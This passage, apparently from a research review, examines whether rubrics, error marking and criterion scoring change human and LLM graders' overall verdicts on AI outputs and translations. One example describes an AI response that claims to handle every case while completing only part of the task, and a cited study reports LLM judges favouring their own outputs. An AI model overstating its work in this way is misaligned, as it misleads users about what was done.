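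It is less clear what the graders privately thought. One task in the collection asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's query language "to handle all the cases". The human rubric requires the response to acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle every case and to use specific libraries that the user never mentioned. One response claims to handle every case but completes only part of the task, while the other admits the problem and offers to handle a limited set of queries. A grader who chose the first response because of the model-written rubric might have been persuaded by it or only complying with it.

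Zhang and colleagues describe their graders as restricted to the rubrics they received, so the graders may well have followed the rubrics without changing their own judgements. The researchers did not separately ask the graders which output they themselves preferred. They also do not report which rubric the graders used first or how long the graders waited before using the second, so memory of the first choice may have affected the second.

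### Where the right answers came from

The researchers are unlikely to have written the human rubrics to fit the reference answers, which would have made the 92 per cent figure mean little. The pairs and their preference labels came from existing datasets, and annotators then wrote the human rubrics from the user's instruction, without seeing either response. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer combined their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The researchers also spot-checked rubrics against other model responses to make sure they could distinguish good answers from bad.

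The labels and the rubrics may still reflect similar ideas about quality, because professional evaluators of language models tend to share standards. In that case, the 92 per cent partly measures how well one group of evaluators predicts another's judgements. The finding that the graders' choices changed doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct.

The selection of pairs matters more, because Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult cases. In many of them, the worse response was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. A rubric is likely to make more difference to such pairs than to ordinary ones, where first impressions and careful checks usually lead to the same judgement. Difficult pairs are the best for distinguishing relabelling from honest agreement, but they make the 31 points a poor guide to everyday grading.

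The experiment had no condition in which people judged without a rubric, so although at least one kind of rubric must have affected the two graders' choices, we can't tell which. If they would have been right 90 per cent of the time without a rubric, the human rubrics hardly helped them and Gemini's misled them badly. If they would have been right 60 per cent of the time, Gemini's rubrics had almost no effect and the human ones helped a lot.

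### LLM judges with and without a rubric

Zhang and colleagues had each LLM judge pairs from the collection without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often some of the models matched the reference answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
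| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two of the models did worse than the 50 per cent that guessing would give. The researchers had chosen many pairs in which the worse response was superficially more attractive, which may help explain the low scores.

Human rubrics made a large difference to every model's accuracy, while most models gained only a few points from writing their own. A model that writes its own rubric may just list what it would have looked for anyway, which would give it little reason to change its verdict. The models' rubrics were quite different from the human ones, though. Across five methods of generating rubrics, models reproduced between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human one. Accuracy is also a poor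 measure of how many verdicts changed. Gemini-3-Flash gained only 1.6 points from its own rubrics, which could mean that it kept nearly all its verdicts or that it changed many in both directions.

Even part of a human rubric improved Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy. With two randomly chosen human criteria, its accuracy was 75.4 per cent, about two-thirds of the way from its score without a rubric to its score with the full human rubrics. This fits the idea that a rubric can help by pointing out one important thing the judge has overlooked, such as an impossible request.

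A prompt in these experiments told the judges to base their whole evaluation on the rubric, so one would expect a model that follows instructions to change its verdict. More surprisingly, the judges sometimes did not follow this instruction, and the criteria alone did not determine their overall verdicts. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one response failed to provide it, but chose that response anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both responses met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that was not in the rubric.

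An LLM judge often agrees better with people when it has a rubric, but those people may have been following written criteria too. In an experiment from *RAVEL* (2026), a judge with a rubric ranked pairs of AI-written texts in the same order as human scorers 88 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of writing task, compared with 72 to 78 per cent without the rubric. The human scorers had all trained on written guidelines, so the rubric may have brought the judge closer to the standards they had learned. The comparison can't show whether the scorers would have preferred the same texts without guidelines.

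*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five LLM judges with six versions of each rubric and found that clarifying the rubrics made the judges agree more with one another but not with humans. The judges may have converged on an interpretation of the rubrics that people do not share.

### Checklists and agreement between people

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) developed TICK, a method in which a language model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They reported that people scoring AI responses agreed with each other more often when given these checklists. This is evidence that the checklists affected the scores, but perhaps only by giving the scorers a common pass mark.

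Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024), in *LMUnit*, reported a similar result for "natural language unit tests", which are explicit criteria that a response can satisfy or fail. Expert raters agreed more when they judged outputs against these tests than when they gave ordinary preferences. But the two kinds of judgement answer different questions. Two people can agree that an answer to a tenant mentions no deadline and still disagree about whether it is better than another answer. Higher agreement on the tests therefore does not mean that the rubric has brought raters' overall preferences closer together.

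The same work shows that a rubric total can move closer to people's preferences even when those preferences don't change. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a language model to score responses and tested it on a benchmark of human preferences. The model chose the preferred response 91.6 per cent of the time without splitting quality into separate tests, and 90.5 per cent when it scored several tests and weighted them equally. Accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent when the researchers fitted the weights to some of the preferences. Different weights might also close some of the gap between the lawyers' rubric totals and their colleagues' choices.

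### The search for a before-and-after study

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that recorded the same graders' overall verdicts on AI outputs before and after they applied a rubric. It also found no study that randomly assigned human graders to work with or without a rubric and asked both groups for the same kind of overall verdict.

The closest design is OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 people from 19 countries saw questions on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each question, they ranked four possible answers, then rated six criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this). They could also add their own criteria.

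The researchers did not ask participants to rank the same four answers again after writing their criteria, so they could not see whether thinking about criteria changed participants' preferences. Because the criteria came after the ranking, some participants may also have chosen them to justify the answer they already liked. Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on new answers partly to address a related problem, that participants had written the criteria after seeing the original answers.

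For this test, 685 of the original participants returned and 297 new people joined. Everyone ranked three answers to each question, two of which were new. The researchers scored the answers with rubrics built from the whole group's criteria and checked how often people preferred the answer with the higher score. Both returning and new participants did so a little over 60 per cent of the time.

If writing and rating criteria had permanently changed people's preferences, the returning participants might have followed the rubrics more closely than the newcomers did. There is no sign of a large difference, but this is a weak test. The rubrics combined many people's opinions, so a participant could have come to follow her own criteria more closely without agreeing more with the group's. The newcomers also came from a wider range of countries. The returning participants ranked the new answers without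 the rubrics in front of them, so an effect that lasts only while a grader is using the criteria would not have shown up.

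## Translation and content moderation: item-by-item labels against overall verdicts

Translation researchers have long been able to ask graders either to score a whole translation or to mark its errors one by one. Content moderators can similarly ask people whether a post breaks a rule, or ask whether it contains features such as threats or slurs and work out the verdict from the answers. Researchers in both fields have tried the two approaches on the same material.

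### How error marking produces a score

Under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), graders highlight each error in a translation, give it a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and label it major or minor. A formula, rather than the grader, then calculates the score by adding up the penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version in which a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A passage too garbled to pick out separate errors adds 25. Graders mark at most five errors in each segment, so each segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25.

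Suppose a German notice tells tenants to apply by 30 June. Translation A reads smoothly but gives the date as 13 June, a major mistranslation, so it gets 5 penalty points. Translation B has the right date but also has two awkward phrases, a grammatical slip and a missing comma. It gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1 points, so it is the better translation under MQM. Someone giving overall scores might well prefer A, especially if she didn't check the date.

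As with the tenancy rubric, the result depends on the weights. If a major error deducted only 2 points, A would win. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

They started from the idea that graders base any overall score on the errors they notice, whether or not they write them down. If so, marking the errors should produce much the same ranking as overall scores from equally skilled graders.

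### Professionals with and without error marking

Freitag and colleagues tested this on translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. They used ten sets of translations from English to German, three of them by people, and ten from Chinese to English, two of them by people. Machines produced the rest.

The conference already had scores for most of these, from researchers and translators for German and from crowd workers for English. Freitag and colleagues collected three more sets of judgements. Crowd workers gave each segment an overall score from 0 to 6, six professional translators per language pair did the same, and another six professionals marked errors under MQM. The table compares the resulting rankings by counting how many pairs of systems they put in the same order. The count leaves out one tie and one set of translations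 that the conference hadn't ranked.

| Rankings compared | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT scores and professionals' error marking | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers' and professionals' overall scores | 42 of 45 | 27 of 44 |
| Professionals' overall scores and professionals' error marking | 44 of 45 | 44 of 44 |

The ranking based on error marking reversed much of the original ranking. For Chinese, the two rankings agreed no more often than expected by chance. But professionals who only gave overall scores produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors, so most of the change seems to come from using professionals and collecting more careful ratings, rather than from marking errors. Professional skill may not explain the whole difference from the crowd workers, because each segment received three professional ratings but only one crowd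 rating.

One of the German translations was a deliberate paraphrase. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as possible. The conference's raters placed it last and the crowd workers placed it fifth, but both groups of professionals placed it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that having to point to specific errors helps stop graders from penalising a translation just because it isn't literal. It may help, but the professionals who gave overall scores ranked the paraphrase equally high without doing so.

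Freitag and colleagues also report that error marking separated human from machine translations more clearly than overall scores did. Some of this is due to the different scales. For Chinese, the professionals' average overall scores ranged from 3.89 to 4.34, and the gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine translation was 0.26, or 58 per cent of that range. With error marking (MQM), the averages ranged from 3.43 to 5.85 and the same gap was 1.41, which is also 58 per cent. For German, the gap was 20 per cent of the range with overall scores and 27 per cent with error marking, so error marking itself may have made some difference there.

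System averages combine thousands of ratings, which could hide disagreements about individual segments. For individual segments, the rank correlation between the professionals' overall scores and their colleagues' MQM scores was only about 0.5. But people using the same scheme can disagree at least as much, so this correlation doesn't show that error marking changed many individual verdicts. In the experiments behind *Error Span Annotation*, the segment scores of two groups who both used MQM had a rank correlation below 0.2, although the translations and the number of ratings were different.

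Itemised marking also leaves a lot of room for personal standards. Of the six professionals who marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, the strictest gave 79 per cent more penalty points than the most lenient, on roughly equal amounts of work. To avoid bias, Freitag and colleagues had different professionals mark errors and give overall scores. This was sensible for comparing the methods, but because nobody scored the same translation both ways, the study can't show whether marking errors changed anyone's overall verdict.

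### Marking errors and then giving a score

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two approaches. Graders highlight each error and label it major or minor, without giving its type. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marked errors still visible. ESA's designers expected the marking to "prime" graders to take the errors into account and score more accurately.

They tested ESA on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human translator, using an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation as the standard. Eight bilingual graders and a separate group of ten translators used ESA, while ten experienced MQM graders repeated the MQM evaluation. ESA and the repeated MQM evaluation each put 94.9 per cent of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the standard. ESA was quicker, averaging 34 seconds per segment compared with 49 for MQM.

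It is less certain whether marking errors improved the scores. The conference had earlier collected overall scores for the same translations without error marking, and those scores did worse at reproducing the standard's ranking of systems. For individual segments, their rank correlation with the standard was only slightly lower, at 0.209 compared with 0.227 and 0.250 for the two ESA groups. The people and the software had also changed, so even this small improvement may not be due to marking errors.

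ESA's designers also applied an MQM-style formula to the errors each grader had marked, which allows a more informative comparison between two scores from the same grader. In both groups, the formula's totals matched the standard less well than the graders' own scores did. For the bilingual graders, the rank correlation was 0.170 for the totals and 0.227 for their own scores. The overall scores therefore seem to contain information that is missing from the list of errors.

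The checks on graders' attention support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, so that one ended with "the meeting squirrels tense". ESA graders scored the damaged version below the original 86 per cent of the time, and the average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, but they highlighted the random words only 56 per cent of the time. Some may have noticed the words without marking them. Their overall scores reflected faults they had not marked, so a total calculated from the marked errors would have understated how bad they thought these translations were.

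A common scheme doesn't ensure that people find the same errors either. The original MQM graders marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while those in the new experiment marked 0.53 in the same translations. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the change of graders. The two groups still ranked the systems almost identically, presumably because the second group overlooked errors at a similar rate in all the systems' translations.

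### The translation evaluations of 2025 and 2026

Freitag and colleagues' finding that human translations beat machine ones is now mostly of historical interest. According to *REBEAL* (2026), the human translation still came first in five of six cases in the conference's MQM evaluations of 2022 and 2023, but this pattern did not hold in 2024. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that by 2025 human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. The change had already appeared under MQM, so the conference's later use of ESA cannot fully explain it.

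In 2025 the conference used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. The correlation between graders' ESA scores ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Each of these languages had only three or four graders, so the extremes may be unreliable, but agreement was also low for Chinese (0.23) and Japanese (0.28), which had about 40 graders each. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the number of errors graders marked nor how fast they worked predicted how well they agreed. Listing faults before scoring is evidently not enough to make graders agree on the score.

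Literary translations unexpectedly received the highest scores. This may be because the organisers selected most of the other texts for difficulty, but not the literary ones. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that graders who have just been looking for errors may give high scores to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice. If so, marking errors did affect the overall scores, by drawing attention away from a quality that is hard to mark as an error. A rubric for chatbot answers could have the same effect if its criteria left out something important.

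More recent experiments have changed the instructions and the layout while keeping the error marking. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, first gave professional translators clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means. A score from 45 to 60, for example, meant that the translation conveyed the main ideas but needed substantial revision. Graders marked 3.5 errors per segment with the new instructions and 2.8 with the old ones. The average difference between two graders' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The new instructions therefore affected both what graders marked and how they scored it, although the smaller differences between graders could simply reflect a shared understanding of the scale.

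The researchers then kept the new instructions and varied how many translations of the same text a grader saw at once. With three side by side, graders took 53.7 seconds per segment instead of 77.8, and their scores differed by 17 points instead of 20. Every system's average score rose by 1.6 to 6.5 points, and the human translation moved from fifth place to third. Overall scores can thus change with the number of translations shown together, even when the criteria stay the same. This is another reason to be careful with the experiment on lawyers described earlier, in which one method put answers side by side and the other used a rubric.

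For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have graders compare translations this way, using a form of ESA. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the graders marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 annotated items, or about 5.5 per item, across 48 systems. They rated about half of the errors as major and did not record error types. The conference is in November, and *Pearmut* (2026), which describes the graders' software, lists the official findings as still to appear.

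### Asking about facts and asking about rules

In content moderation, the overall verdict is usually whether something breaks a rule. Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people factual questions about the features of images and texts, and asked others whether the same items broke a rule about those features. People labelled the material differently depending on which question they were asked. If a rule were just a list of features, it should make no difference whether people applied it themselves or a researcher applied it to their factual answers.

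Balagopalan and colleagues also found that models trained on factual labels reached significantly different judgements from models trained on people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. The choice of labels could affect performance more than factors that usually get much more attention, such as the amount of training data. According to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology summary published by insideHPC (2023), models trained on the wrong kind of data are often harsher than people would be.

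Some of this harshness could come from errors accumulating across features. Suppose a rule forbids posts that contain a threat, a slur or a call for violence, and people wrongly report each feature in 5 per cent of harmless posts. If these errors are independent, people will report at least one feature in about 14 per cent of harmless posts (1 − 0.95³), and those posts will count as violations. Someone asked directly whether a post breaks the rule can consider it as a whole and see that it is harmless.

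People who judge whether a post breaks the rule may also make allowances that aren't written into it. They might notice a slur but decide that the post should stay up because the writer is quoting someone else in order to object. A third possibility is that they see the features themselves differently. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Misjudge Rule Violations* that people would label the features differently if they knew the labels would be used for a judgement. For example, a moderator who doesn't want to punish the writer might decide that a remark is not a threat.

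This last possibility is close to relabelling, because the verdict affects which features people report. It should show up when people judge whether a post breaks the rule and then list the features they saw. If they are relabelling, the slur should be missing from their list, but if they are only making allowances, they should report it and still let the post stand. Comparing one group's verdicts with another group's factual answers can't distinguish relabelling from making allowances, or show that any one person changed her mind.

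### Hate speech with and without detailed guidelines

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, studied how written guidelines affect verdicts on hate speech. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

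| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not raise agreement. Röttger and colleagues found no systematic difference between the posts that annotators given only the definition disagreed about among themselves and those that divided the group giving personal views. This suggests that people with only a definition mostly relied on their own opinions. Since the groups given the definition and the guidelines answered the same question, the detail of the guidelines must account for nearly all of the difference between them.

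The published figures also give a rough idea of whether the guidelines made people stricter on average. Fleiss' kappa, the version used here, calculates chance agreement as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all labels that are "hateful". The figures in the table imply that the less common label made up about 20 per cent of labels in the group giving personal views and about 17 per cent in the group with detailed guidelines, but they don't show which label that was. If it was the same one in both groups, the guidelines hardly changed the overall share of posts that people called hateful. Many individual verdicts may still have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as they did with the shared pass mark described earlier.

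Because the researchers assigned people at random, the guidelines very probably caused the rise in agreement, and some people must have given labels they would not have given otherwise. But each person worked under only one set of instructions, so we can't tell whose labels changed. We also can't rule out that people were only complying with the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues intend something close to this, since they describe detailed guidelines as a way to have people apply one specified belief instead of their own.

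People wrote the posts in this experiment, as they do most of the material that moderators judge. Moderators also usually apply an official policy, so it can make sense for them to set their own opinions aside. There is often no such policy on what makes a chatbot's answer good, and developers may want graders' own opinions. The translation studies are closer to chatbot grading because their graders judged the quality of machine output, though a translation has an original to check it against and most chatbot answers do not.

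## Overall and criterion scores given by the same graders

When a grader gives an answer both an overall score and a score on each criterion, researchers can check how closely they match. A very close match looks like relabelling. The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, would tend to produce such a match because the grader's overall impression influences the separate scores. For example, a grader who likes the friendly answer about the tenant's deposit might give it a high score for accuracy without checking the law.

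But criterion scores can also match overall scores because the criteria cover what the grader cares about when she judges an answer overall. Or good answers may be good in every way. A stronger model tends to write answers that are both more accurate and clearer, so even a grader who judged accuracy and clarity separately would give scores that rise and fall together.

### Telling a halo from real quality

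The most direct test is to change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. A researcher could make the tenancy answer sound more confident without changing its facts. If graders then report fewer factual errors, the tone has affected a score it should not affect.

Researchers can also have different people score different criteria, so that a grader's impression of one criterion doesn't affect their score on another. This only partly solves the problem, because someone who scores only accuracy still reads the whole answer and may form an opinion of it before giving a score.

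An easier method is to compare correlations within and between graders. Suppose Anna's accuracy scores correlate at 0.9 with her own overall scores but only at 0.6 with Ben's. Answers that are good in every way would raise both correlations, so the gap must come from something peculiar to Anna. She may have liked some answers more than Ben did and given them higher accuracy scores as a result. But she may also have found errors that Ben missed and lowered both of her scores because of them, which would be honest grading. The comparison also misses any halo effect that graders share, such as when a friendly tone leads all of them to give higher accuracy scores.

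### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2

The strongest correlation in data on AI outputs comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that Nvidia released for training reward models, which score another model's responses during its training. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, of which helpfulness is the closest to an overall judgement.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) |
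|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

The correlations are Pearson's r, which is 1 when the two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness, and concludes that the labels partly reflect something other than the criteria they are named for.

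Wang and colleagues have a more innocent explanation, which is that nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so factual accuracy mattered more in deciding which ones were helpful. The correlation was lower, at 0.853, in the earlier HelpSteer dataset, whose responses came from a weaker model. But the procedure had also changed. HelpSteer used one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 used at least three, and the researchers kept the scores of the three who agreed most. Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations. Removing careless scores can raise a correlation even if annotators give correctness no more weight than before.

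The agreement figures give a rough idea of how much of the 0.943 is peculiar to individual annotators. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it roughly equals the correlation between two annotators who use the scale in the same way. Suppose correctness and helpfulness were really the same quality, and an annotator's random errors on one score had nothing to do with her errors on the other. The correlation between the two scores could then be no higher than

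√(0.791 × 0.793) ≈ 0.79

If the researchers averaged three annotators' scores before calculating the correlation, each 0.79 becomes (3 × 0.79) / (1 + 2 × 0.79), and the ceiling rises to about 0.92. The actual correlation is above both ceilings, but only just above the higher one. So an annotator who rated a response as more helpful than her colleagues did probably tended to rate it as more correct too.

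Either a halo effect or overlapping definitions would produce this pattern. The annotation guidelines derive mainly from those of *HelpSteer* (2023), where the lowest correctness score covers false information, attempts at the wrong task and irrelevant responses. The lowest helpfulness score is for responses that miss the essence of what the user wanted. If a tenant wants her deposit back and the response accurately explains how to get a landlord to do repairs, an annotator could honestly give it a low score on both attributes.

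If a good impression of a response raised every score, coherence should also correlate closely with helpfulness, but the correlation is only about 0.5. This is weak evidence against a general halo effect, because coherence scores had little room to vary. The low correlations for complexity and verbosity are even weaker evidence, because neither scale runs from bad to good, so an annotator who likes a response has no reason to rate it as more verbose.

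Annotators' explanations are not conclusive evidence either. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for preferring one response to another. Annotators mentioned factors close to the HelpSteer attributes in 90.1 per cent of cases and style in only 5.9 per cent. The paper takes this as a sign that they followed its guidance to concentrate on substance. But the guidance may also have taught them which reasons to give, regardless of what influenced their preferences.

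### Overall scores and checklists in InFoBench

A dataset with much narrower criteria gives a different result. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) had three experts in language technology evaluate responses from five models. The experts first gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, then answered yes-or-no questions about the separate requirements of the instruction. The rubric total was the share of "yes" answers. Even a minor deviation from a requirement counted as a "no".

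Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared the experts' overall scores with their checklist scores in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They report Kendall's tau values of 0.534 and 0.551 in two analyses. Leaving ties aside, this means that the two scores put about 77 per cent of response pairs in the same order.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.54 exaggerates the difference from HelpSteer2, because tau is usually lower than Pearson's r for the same data. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the two are related by

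tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

A Pearson correlation of 0.943 then corresponds to a tau of about 0.78. The conversion is rough for scales with only a few levels, but comparing 0.78 with 0.54 is fairer, and the difference is still substantial.

Part of this difference comes from how the checklist produces a total. One of the instructions asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its checklist has eight yes-or-no questions. Suppose response A meets every requirement except that one review has two sentences and the summary has three. Response B gets all the lengths right, but all ten reviews are positive. A fails two questions and scores 6 out of 8, while B fails one and scores 7. Yet an expert could reasonably give A a 4 overall because its errors are slight, and B a 3 because it ignores the request for negative reviews.

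If the question about positive and negative reviews counted three times as much as the others, A would score 8 out of 10 and B 7 out of 10, in line with the expert's overall scores. Huynh and colleagues also point out that a plain ratio ignores how much each requirement matters to the overall judgement. The experts' checklist answers are therefore probably more closely related to their overall scores than a tau of 0.54 suggests.

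Even so, wholesale relabelling does not easily explain these results. The experts gave their overall scores before they reached the checklist, so they could have fitted their answers to those scores. But then the share of "yes" answers should have followed the overall scores more closely than it did. Checklist questions also leave less room for relabelling than a broad score for correctness. As with the missing deadline, an expert who likes response A still has to admit that its summary has three sentences. The total share of "yes" answers could still hide a halo effect on vaguer questions, such as whether the summary captures the key points.

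The data cannot show whether the checklist changed anyone's mind. Qin and colleagues put the overall score first precisely so that the checklist would not influence it, and the experts did not give another one afterwards. (Experiments that vary the scoring order come closer to testing this.)

Overall and criterion scores can match at least as well when different people give them. For three sets of student essays, Huynh and colleagues compared one group's overall scores with another group's criterion scores and found a tau of 0.59 to 0.68. A grader's private impression could not have produced this match, so much of it must come from the essays themselves or from tastes that graders share. The match was weaker in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, where lay readers' helpfulness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the researchers' rubric scores.

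None of these figures can replace the missing cross-grader correlation in HelpSteer2, because the materials, scales and statistics differ. Nvidia's annotations would allow a proper comparison, since several people scored each response. If the correlation between one annotator's correctness scores and another's helpfulness scores were almost as high as agreement between annotators allows, the two labels would have to measure overlapping things or reflect impressions that annotators share. A much lower correlation would suggest something specific to each annotator.

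### Confident wording and reported errors

Correlations don't show the direction of influence, so experiments that change one feature are useful. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran one in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models of that period such as Llama 2. They told the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowd workers gave the answers overall scores, and another marked whether the answers contained particular kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, in case the change of tone had altered the facts.

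The crowd workers missed some factual errors whatever the tone, but they missed more in the assertive answers. They reported factual errors more often in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Confident wording therefore affected a criterion score that should have depended only on facts. The effect may not have come from an overall impression, since people might believe a confident statement more readily without liking the answer any better. The design does not separate these two explanations.

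Another part of the study comes closer to showing a halo effect in the strict sense. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal response with one that the same model had written for a different request. The misplaced response was bound to be irrelevant, but it should have contained about as many false statements as the other. Crowd workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced response. The researchers suspect that the workers decided the response was bad and then assumed it contained errors.

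Crowd workers were, however, no more likely to mark the misplaced responses for repetition or for refusing to answer. Refusals are easy to see, and graders agreed about them much more than about factual errors (0.94 compared with 0.64, on a measure similar to kappa). This fits the expectation that an overall impression will most affect criteria that are hard to check. The people marking errors had not given any overall score, so splitting the work between groups was not enough to stop overall impressions from affecting the error marks.

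*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) applies the same method to language models. It had an LLM rate business models after adding a sentence saying that a particular person backed them. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk instead of an unknown person shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points, which the paper calls a halo effect. But a famous investor's support might be evidence about the business, so this is a less clear test than changing the tone of an answer.

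### Four criteria and an overall preference

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has more detailed data on how people's criterion judgements relate to their overall judgements. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages. For each pair, one annotator chose the better response on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and the better one overall, and gave a written reason for each judgement. Annotators could also call a tie.

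The share of ties was 13.8 per cent for overall quality, 38.4 per cent for naturalness, 42.7 per cent for relevance, 72.4 per cent for truthfulness and 94.6 per cent for safety. If annotators had copied their overall preference onto each criterion, these figures would be about equal. Yet in at least 58.6 per cent of pairs, they preferred one response overall and judged the two equally truthful. In 225 pairs (10.2 per cent), they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another.

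In one example, two responses name different films as the actor Chris Tucker's first. The annotator looked up the answer and preferred the accurate response on truthfulness and overall, but rated the other three criteria as ties, so the error affected only one criterion score. A grader strongly influenced by the halo effect might also have rated the wrong answer as less relevant or less natural.

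The pattern varies greatly between languages. The French annotators called a tie on 4.9 per cent of pairs for overall quality, 4.9 per cent for relevance and 95.1 per cent for naturalness. Their reasons averaged about 53 words for both overall quality and relevance, but 21 to 32 words for the other criteria. They may have treated overall quality as nearly the same thing as relevance. The Hindi annotators rarely called a tie on relevance, naturalness or overall quality. There were only 15 annotators across all seven languages, so some of these differences may reflect personal habits.

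Mikhailov and colleagues mainly analyse how well LLM judges reproduce the human labels, not how the annotators' overall preferences depended on the criteria. The 225 pairs with conflicting criteria would be the best data for studying that dependence, because the overall preference in those pairs can show which criterion counted for more. But annotators recorded no overall preference before they saw the criteria, so the data could not show that considering the criteria had changed anyone's preference.

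### Asking LLM judges about criteria together or separately

Researchers can ask an LLM judge about each criterion in a separate request, so that its answer about one criterion cannot influence its answer about another. This is impossible with a person who remembers the output. Huynh and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with separate requests and with a single request covering all the criteria. On the InFoBench questions, the correlation (tau) between GPT-4o's answers and the experts' was 0.464 with separate requests and 0.167 with a single request. For Llama, the correlations were 0.445 and 0.166.

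The results for student essays were less one-sided. Across 26 comparisons on individual criteria, scores from separate requests agreed significantly better with human scores in 17, and scores from a single request agreed significantly better in four. All four were with GPT-4o, for which scores from separate requests agreed significantly better in only six of 13 comparisons.

A halo effect may not explain why single requests did so badly on InFoBench. The models strongly favoured "yes" when they answered all the questions at once. If a strong overall impression had shaped these answers, they should have matched the model's own overall scores especially well, but they matched them less well than the separate answers did (for GPT-4o, a tau of 0.455 compared with 0.640). The models seem to have been answering "yes" whatever the question, rather than fitting their answers to an overall verdict.

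Other studies find little or no advantage in separate requests. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions about newer LLM judges whether they used separate requests or a single one. In *PRIMEAPE*, separating the criteria lowered twelve judges' average accuracy in matching human preferences by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 3 points when the judges also had to write reasons. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges favoured their own outputs slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time, possibly because a narrow question makes it easier to explain away a failure.

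## Experiments on judging the parts before the whole

Qin and colleagues collected the overall score before the checklist in case scoring the parts first affected it. Singer and LeMahieu tested whether it does in *The Effect of Scoring Order* (2011), using school essays instead of AI outputs.

### Four ways of scoring the same essays

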